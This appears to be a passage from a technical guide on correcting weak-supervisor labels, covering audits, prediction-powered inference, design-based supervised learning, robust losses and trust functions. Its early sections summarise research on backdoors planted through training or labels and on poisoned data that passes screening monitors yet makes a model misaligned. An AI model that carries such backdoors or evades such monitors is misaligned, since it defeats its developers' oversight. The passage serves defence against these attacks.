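### Why a low error rate can hide serious harm

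An error rate counts every wrong label equally, but harm depends on what the student learns and how people use it. Suppose 100,000 invoices are labeled as fraudulent or legitimate, 150 of them come from one supplier, and 100 of those 150 have wrong labels. A student that recognizes the supplier will probably learn the wrong answer for all of its invoices. If a company then uses the student to screen thousands of that supplier's invoices, the student will make far more than 100 mistakes.

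The team can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which kinds of items would do the most harm if mislabeled and sampling those more heavily. With gold labels for twenty of that supplier's items, the team would find about 13 errors.

An extreme case is a *backdoor*, behavior that a model shows only when the input contains a particular trigger, so measuring the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs does not detect it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

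That result concerns a dishonest trainer, not dishonest labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor can't have the same protection if it enters the model only through the training labels. The student has to learn the trigger rule from labeled examples, and a defender who has the model and as many labeled examples of the trigger can learn it the same way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, attackers and defenders both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn and both failed when it was hard.

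No efficient test can distinguish errors chosen with a pseudorandom function from chance errors, so similar reasoning applies to them. Efficiently training a student and measuring its accuracy is one such test, so the student must do about as well as it would with chance errors.

This is less reassuring in practice, because the student sees 100,000 weak labels while the team has perhaps 1,000 gold ones. The student can learn a pattern that is too rare to show up in the gold sample. Kaneko's result also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and it doesn't help anyone notice that a backdoor exists.

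Several findings from late 2026 show the limits of screening training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which data could pass a screening monitor and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developers did not want. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that content screens flagged almost none of the false answers that had a similar effect on a model. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data that does little on its own.

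These studies mostly concern poisoned training data for language models, and none tests labels from a weak supervisor. They do suggest that a team shouldn't approve a batch of labels only because it looks harmless or does no damage when a student trains on it alone. The team should also test a student trained on the full mixture.

### Defenses that don't need a cluster

Some defenses work even if the planted errors have no visible pattern. One is a *provenance record*, which shows who or what produced each label, when, and under which instructions. It doesn't prevent sabotage, but if the team finds a planted error using a gold label, they can check the other labels from that source and remove them if necessary. The people who supply labels must not be able to edit the record.

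Provenance also lets the team audit each source separately. Suppose an annotator supplied 500 labels and 100 of them are wrong. An audit of 1,000 random items would include only about five of that annotator's labels, too few to reveal the high error rate. Checking 50 of the annotator's labels against gold labels would reveal about 10 errors, compared with 4 for an annotator whose error rate is 8%.

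Limiting the share of labels from any one source works best when items are assigned at random. An annotator who supplies 8% of the labels and can choose which items to label could produce the tie described above. With random assignment, the same annotator supplies about 8% of the labels in every large group. Where the other annotators are right, correct labels then outnumber wrong ones, and the idealized student learns the correct answer. Error-prone groups are more vulnerable. In slice B, where honest annotators are wrong 40% of the time, a saboteur with more than a sixth of the labels can make most of them wrong, since 1/6 + 5/6 × 40% = 50%.

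Random assignment protects very small groups less, because a saboteur may receive most of a group's items by luck. The limit on shares must also apply to people, not accounts. If one model produces all the labels, meeting the limit requires using several supervisors.

Independent second labels reduce a saboteur's control further, but they cost more. Suppose colluding annotators make up 8% of a large crowd and the team assigns items at random.

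| Labeling plan | Items on which the group controls the outcome | Cost for 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 8% | 100,000 labels |
| Majority of three labels | 1.8% | 300,000 labels |
| Two labels, with a gold label for each disagreement | 0.6% | 200,000 labels and many gold labels |

The third plan gives the group the least control, but honest mistakes also cause disagreements. Two annotators who each err independently on 8% of yes-or-no items will disagree on 14.7% of them, so the plan would need about 14,700 gold labels. A team that can't afford that many could drop the disputed items, or use second labels only where mistakes would do serious harm.

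All these figures assume that the second label is independent of the first, so the second annotator should not see the first label or work for the same contractor. A second language model is a weaker safeguard than a second person with no connection to the first, because different models often make the same mistakes, as they did in Kohli's experiment.

If the weak supervisor is a model that someone else trained, it may be possible to neutralize a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that this works for certain tasks in which the answer to one question follows from the answers to other, random questions. The simplest example is a linear function, for which

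f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

The team picks r at random, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. In a suitable number system, each query on its own is completely random, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. The method needs no access to the model's parameters, but it works only if the true label of x + r is the sum of the true labels of x and r. Judgments about comments or photographs generally lack this structure, so those tasks still need provenance records, limits on each source and second labels.

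## Correcting for errors that cannot be located

A team that can't find the remaining errors in its labels can still limit their harm, but how well depends on what the labels are for. Estimating a total, such as the number of unsafe comments in a dataset, is easiest because the team only needs to know how far the errors shift the total. Training a strong student is harder because the student may learn some of the errors. Correcting individual labels is hardest because the team has to know which ones are wrong.

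### Correcting an estimate

Suppose the 100,000 items in the running example are online comments, and the weak labels mark 20% of them as unsafe. The audit of 1,000 random comments found 120 wrong labels. The supervisor had missed an unsafe comment in 90 of these cases and flagged a safe one in 30. The misses outnumber the false alarms by 60 in 1,000, or 6 percentage points, so a better estimate of the unsafe share is 26%.

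Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this correction into a general method. If 1 stands for unsafe and 0 for safe, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ wᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − wⱼ),

where the first sum covers the weak labels w of all N items and the second covers the n items that also have a gold label y. Averaged over all the random samples the team could have drawn, the second term equals the mean true label minus the mean weak label. Adding the mean weak label leaves the mean true label, so the estimate is unbiased.

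This argument does not depend on which items are wrong, so the estimate is equally valid whether the errors arise by chance, follow a hidden attribute or were planted. This holds provided the gold sample is random and, if sabotage is possible, the team draws it after the labels are fixed.

The team knows the mean weak label exactly, so the uncertainty comes from the gold sample. The difference y − w is 1 for 90 of the 1,000 comments, −1 for 30 and 0 for the rest, which gives it a variance of 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.1164. The 95% interval is therefore

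26% ± 1.96 · √(0.1164/1,000), or 26% ± 2.1 points.

With the gold labels alone, the variance would be 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924 and the interval would be 26% ± 2.7 points. The team would need about 1,650 gold labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate without the weak labels.

Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the *difference estimator*. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities that minimize an average loss. They assume that the supervisor did not learn from the gold labels used for the correction. If it did, it would be unusually accurate on those items and the correction would be too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) covers this case with a method that gives more precise estimates than reserving some of the gold labels for training.

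The corrected figure applies only to the whole dataset. Adding 6 points to the rate for each source of comments would be right only if the errors affected every source equally. The team can repeat the calculation within one source, but a source with a tenth of the comments has about 100 gold labels, so the interval would be roughly 6.7 points either side of the estimate.

### When weak labels make an estimate worse

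Weak labels can also add more noise than information. Suppose only 2% of comments are unsafe and the supervisor mislabels 8% of all comments. With 1,000 gold labels, the corrected estimate has an interval of about ±1.7 percentage points, nearly twice as wide as the ±0.9 points from gold labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the weak labels an adjustable weight λ:

(λ/N) Σ wᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − λwⱼ).

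At λ = 0 this is the gold-only estimate, and at λ = 1 it is the original correction. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the weak labels are biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). In the running example, the best λ is about 0.74, which narrows the interval slightly, to 2.0 points.

With a well-chosen λ, the benefit depends on the correlation between weak and gold labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of gold labels needed falls by a fraction about equal to the square of this correlation. In the example, the correlation is 0.67 (0.45 when squared), so about 550 gold labels with the weak labels are as precise as 1,000 without them.

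In practice the team has to estimate λ from the same small gold sample. The guarantee in *PPI++* that intervals always improve on gold labels alone applies to large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the exact error for small samples and shows that the method beats gold labels alone only if the correlation exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of gold labels. A team with few gold labels and a poor supervisor is better off leaving the weak labels out.

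### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often relate labels to other information, for example to find out whether one group of users posts more unsafe comments than another. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression of this kind on labels that were 90% accurate. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

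Their remedy, *design-based supervised learning* (DSL), replaces each label with a corrected value. A model g first learns from the gold-labeled items to predict the true label from the weak label and anything else recorded about the item. The corrected value is

ỹ = g + (R/π) · (y − g),

where π is the probability that the team would select the item for gold labeling, and R is 1 if it did and 0 if not. The team then runs its regression on ỹ. DSL predicts each item with a version of g that did not train on it.

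Suppose each comment has a 1% chance of selection, and g is 0.1 for a comment that is in fact unsafe. If the team doesn't select the comment, ỹ is 0.1. If it does, ỹ is 0.1 + 100 × 0.9 = 90.1. The average is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 90.1 = 1, which is the true label. The average equals the true label for any value of g, so the errors can follow any pattern, and a bad g only makes the result less precise. But ỹ is useless as a label for an individual comment, since here it is either 0.1 or 90.1 when the true label is 1.

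DSL also allows π to differ between items, as long as the team knows it and it is never zero.

Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets. In 17 of them, the task was to estimate how common a category was, using labels from the language model Flan-UL2. Three of these tasks, each with about 500 texts and 100 gold labels, show how the result depends on the supervisor. The errors are in percentage points.

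| Task | Accuracy of weak labels | Typical error, weak labels only | Typical error, gold labels only | Typical error, DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

For toxicity, DSL barely improved on gold labels alone. For emotion, the uncorrected weak labels had the smallest error because their bias happened to be only 2 points and they avoided the noise of a small gold sample. But their 95% intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time, compared with 94% for DSL. Without gold labels, a team can't tell whether the bias is 2 points or 35.

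Both corrections assume that the gold labels are right. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes this assumption for audits in which ordinary annotators label every sampled item and an expert reviews a random subset. The method applies the DSL formula twice, first to correct the annotators' labels with the expert's and then to correct the weak labels with the result. In experiments on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, its typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone, as long as the annotators' labels contained useful information.

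### How the corrections compare with gold labels alone

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared prediction-powered inference and DSL. They used four datasets of short texts, including product reviews and biographies, and four annotators, including DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression with four explanatory variables to the complete expert labels. They then measured how close each method came to the regression's coefficients with fewer expert labels, repeating every setting 250 times.

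Averaged over datasets and annotators, prediction-powered inference was more accurate than expert labels alone at every sample size, and DSL was considerably more accurate than both at almost every size. The exception was a misinformation dataset, on which DSL did worse than both alternatives at every size. The researchers ruled out several explanations, such as the optimization failing to converge, but did not find the cause. The smallest expert sample was 200, because the corrections became unstable below that.

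*Large Language Model Hacking* reports less favorable results for the corrections. To test hypotheses about groups of texts, the researchers used 18 language models to label texts for 37 annotation tasks. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it reported a difference that the true labels didn't support, or if it missed or reversed one that they did. They also tried 21 ways of using a small gold sample.

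Replacing some weak labels with gold ones, without further correction, left false positives at 30% to 38%, far above the intended 5%. With 100 gold labels and no weak ones, the rate was around 10%. DSL and a related method, confidence-driven inference, also reduced false positives sharply, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture of labels did. Using 1,000 gold labels alone gave the lowest overall risk of a wrong conclusion, about 20%. When there were few gold labels, adding labels from a strong model could lower the risk.

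Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how close the estimates were, while *Large Language Model Hacking* measured whether a result fell on the right side of a significance threshold. A correction can improve an estimate on average and still leave an interval too wide to establish a real difference. GPT-4o was the strongest model in *Large Language Model Hacking*, and a more accurate supervisor should make the corrections more useful. A team should compute the correlation between its weak and gold labels before choosing a method, and make that choice before looking at the result it cares about.

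### Correcting the training loss

The same correction works for training. Let ℓ(x, label) be the loss, the penalty that a student receives when its prediction for x differs from the label. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, minimize

(1/N) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, wᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [ℓ(xⱼ, yⱼ) − ℓ(xⱼ, wⱼ)].

For any fixed student, the average loss on weak labels is the same in the gold sample as in the full dataset, apart from chance differences. The two weak-label terms therefore cancel on average, leaving the loss on the true labels.

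The corrected loss gives each gold-labeled item 100 times the weight of an ordinary item, so that the sample represents the whole dataset. A simpler approach, replacing the weak labels of the 1,000 sampled items with their gold labels and training on everything, would correct only 120 of the 12,000 errors in the running example.

In principle, this correction can fix errors in a group that nobody has identified. Suppose the idealized student treats the unsafe comments in the hidden group as one set and the safe ones as another. In each set, 80% of the weak labels are wrong, but the 90 gold-labeled members show this error rate, and the correction moves the student to the right answer in both sets.

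The repair fails if the student makes finer distinctions. If it divides the 9,000 comments into 900 sets of ten, at least 810 sets contain no gold-labeled item. The correction has no effect on those sets, and the student learns the majority weak label in each. The correction term is also nonzero only where a weak label is wrong, so all its information about the errors comes from 120 items. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error that is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of gold labels. For a network with millions of parameters and 1,000 gold labels, the bound is too large to guarantee anything.

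With a large network, the corrected loss can also fall without limit. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the label. If a gold-labeled item has a wrong weak label, the formula subtracts the loss for that label. A student that memorizes the item can make the subtracted loss arbitrarily large by giving the wrong label a probability near zero. This may be one reason Zhu and colleagues found direct training unstable. They multiply the correction by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the loss is unbiased only at the end.

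The results were mixed. On 120,000 photographs in 100 classes, with gold labels for 20% of them, training with the corrected loss was 5.5 points more accurate than training on the mixture of gold and weak labels. On a version with only 10,000 photographs, the corrected loss reached 8.0% accuracy, compared with 7.7% for the mixture, when a tenth of the data had gold labels, and 13.5%, compared with 13.9%, when a fifth did. With one gold label per class, the two methods were practically equal. For detecting objects around a car, the corrected loss helped when a sixteenth of the data had gold labels and hurt slightly when a quarter did.

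Most of these experiments had gold labels for far more than the 1% in the running example. With only 1%, it is safer to train a handful of students in different ways and use the gold labels to choose between them, since choosing among five candidates requires much less information than adjusting millions of parameters.

### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Some training methods need few or no gold labels, but they work mainly on scattered errors.

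*Early stopping* keeps the student from learning errors that it would have to memorize one by one. It doesn't help with errors that follow a simple rule, such as the wrong labels on the longest prompts in Burns and colleagues' experiment, because the student learns those quickly. The team should choose the stopping point by accuracy on gold labels, because agreement with the weak labels can keep rising while the student learns the errors.

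Burns and colleagues used a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student's own confident predictions. This helps if those predictions are correct, but if the student has learned the supervisor's mistake, the loss reinforces it.

A *robust loss* limits how strongly a single wrong label can influence the student. One example is the absolute difference between the label, coded as 0 or 1, and the predicted probability. If the loss on the true label is ℓ, the loss on the opposite label is 1 − ℓ. In a set where a share ε of the labels is wrong, the average loss is

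(1 − ε) · ℓ + ε · (1 − ℓ) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ + ε.

With ε = 0.08, this is 0.84ℓ + 0.08, which is lowest when the student gives the right answers. With ε = 0.8, it is −0.6ℓ + 0.8, which is lowest when the student gets everything wrong. A robust loss therefore suits errors that occur by chance, but it doesn't help with a hidden group of examples whose labels are mostly wrong if the student can recognize the group.

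### Selecting labels with a trust function

A team can also remove labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use an error predictor, which they call a *trust function*, to estimate the chance that each weak label is right. The student trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. The gold labels for training the function can come from a different dataset in the same format. For multiple-choice questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on MMLU and applied it to five other benchmarks. It worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

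The table gives the accuracy of several students before and after training. The three training sets in each row had the same number of items. The chess students solved no puzzles before training.

| Task | Supervisor and student | Before training | Random weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
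| General knowledge | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

On general knowledge, 98% of the selected labels were right, and the students were statistically as good as or better than those trained on gold labels in six of eight comparisons. Simpler ways of selecting labels did worse. The large OLMo2 model reached only 75.1% on general knowledge when trained on the supervisor's most confident answers. On chess, the large Qwen3 model reached 33.4% when labels were selected by the confidence the supervisor stated in words, which was worse than random selection.

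On chess, training on selected weak labels could beat training on gold ones, mostly because of which puzzles the function selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the weak labels of the selected puzzles with gold labels, the large Qwen3 model's accuracy hardly changed, at 43.6%. The function tended to select easier puzzles, but random puzzles of matching difficulty did not reproduce the gain for the larger students.

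A trust function can't remove errors that its features don't record. In the hidden-attribute world, a function without access to the attribute would give about the same score, 92%, to every comment outside the two slices. If the team kept the top half of those 90,000 comments, it would keep about 4,500 members of the hidden group, and 8% of the kept labels would still be wrong.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the supervisor's activations as features, but these may not record an attribute that the supervisor misses. The student's activations are a better choice here. If they record the attribute, the function may be able to remove the errors that the student would otherwise learn. If they don't, the correct labels will tend to outweigh the errors in training anyway. Even if the filter succeeds, the student has no examples from the hidden group and must rely on what it learned from other comments.

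A small gold sample also limits how precisely the team can set the cutoff. Uzunoğlu and colleagues choose the lowest cutoff at which

r + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) ≤ α,

where r is the error rate among the n gold-labeled items above the cutoff, α is the highest acceptable error rate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. In their test with α at 10%, this kept 16.1% of the labels. With δ at 5%, the team needs at least 150 gold-labeled items above the cutoff even if it finds no errors among them. The guarantee applies to one cutoff fixed in advance, so trying many requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

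### Correcting individual labels

The corrected estimate implies that about 9,000 unsafe comments are labeled "safe" and about 3,000 safe comments are labeled "unsafe", but it doesn't show which ones. If decisions depend on individual comments, the team has four main options.

The most reliable correction is to buy a gold label for every item on which a mistake would be serious. This works for any kind of error, including planted ones, as long as the team doesn't use the weak label to decide which items are high-stakes. Checking only the 20,000 flagged comments would correct the 3,000 false alarms but none of the 9,000 missed comments. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using language-model labels at all for high-stakes decisions about individuals, such as hiring or clinical diagnosis, except as advice under strict human oversight.

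If the team can accept a small number of mistakes, it can send only uncertain items to experts. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) shows how to do this while keeping the overall share of wrong labels below a chosen limit with high probability. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes the method as using a few expert labels to set an uncertainty threshold, then sending every item above it to an expert.

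The number of labels the team must check depends on whether uncertainty tracks the errors. To lower the error rate outside the slices from 8% to 2%, the team has to correct 5,400 of the 7,200 wrong labels. If the uncertainty scores identified the hidden group, 6,750 checks would be enough. If the scores were unrelated to the errors, the team would need 67,500. The 2% limit applies to the dataset as a whole, so the remaining 1,800 errors could all be in one group.

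A second option is to add a supervisor that makes different errors and check the items on which the two disagree. Different errors matter more than high accuracy. Suppose the second supervisor is wrong on a random 20% of comments but handles the hidden group no worse than the others. It would disagree with 5,760 of the first supervisor's 7,200 wrong labels, and finding them would take 22,320 checks. A second supervisor that is 92% accurate but makes the same mistakes as the first would reveal none of them.

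Agreement is also an imperfect way to select training data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on general-knowledge questions for which two supervisors gave the same answer. This raised the large OLMo2 model from 74.7% with random weak labels to 76.7%, but lowered the large Qwen3 model from 86.0% to 85.1%.

Recording the missing attribute can take the least effort if the team has some idea of what it is. In the running example, inverting the hidden group's labels removes three quarters of the leftover errors, but this requires the attribute or a close proxy. If the team knows only that comments from one source have a 16% error rate, it can focus its checks there, but inverting those labels would make most of them wrong.

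The team also has to confirm with gold labels that the attribute predicts errors and not just the supervisor's answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for a language-model judge's preference for long answers. In one set of summaries, length had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings. Longer summaries tended to be better, so the correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones. On another dataset, the correction reduced the share of the two best answers that the judge identified from 58% to 52%.

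The last option is to discard the weak labels. This makes sense if they have almost no correlation with gold labels, if they come from a source the team no longer trusts, or if a student trained on gold labels alone is more accurate on held-out items. It should not be the default, because in Zhu and colleagues' experiments with 10,000 photographs, adding weak labels to the gold ones improved the student at every sample size, though the gain was negligible with one gold label per class.

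### Choosing a remedy

The table assumes a dataset of about 100,000 items. Apart from the first row, it concerns training a student and correcting individual labels.

| Kind of error | About 100 gold labels | About 1,000 gold labels | 10,000 or more gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind, if the team needs only an estimate | Use gold labels alone unless the weak labels correlate strongly with them | Use prediction-powered inference or DSL if the correlation is high enough | Do the same separately for each important group |
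| Chance errors, or a hidden attribute that the student doesn't represent | Train on all the weak labels with early stopping or a robust loss | Choose the stopping point by gold accuracy | Spend most gold labels on high-stakes items |
| A hidden attribute that the student represents | Look for the attribute in outside records and check high-stakes items | Train a trust function on the student's activations and drop the least trusted labels | Try the corrected loss and compare it with training on gold labels alone |
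| Planted errors | Drop labels from distrusted sources and check high-stakes items | Audit each source and add an independent supervisor | Train on gold labels, adding weak labels only from sources that pass an audit |
| Unknown | Check high-stakes items and don't rely on other individual labels | Train several students in different ways and compare them on held-out gold labels | Include students trained with the corrected loss and on gold labels alone in the comparison |
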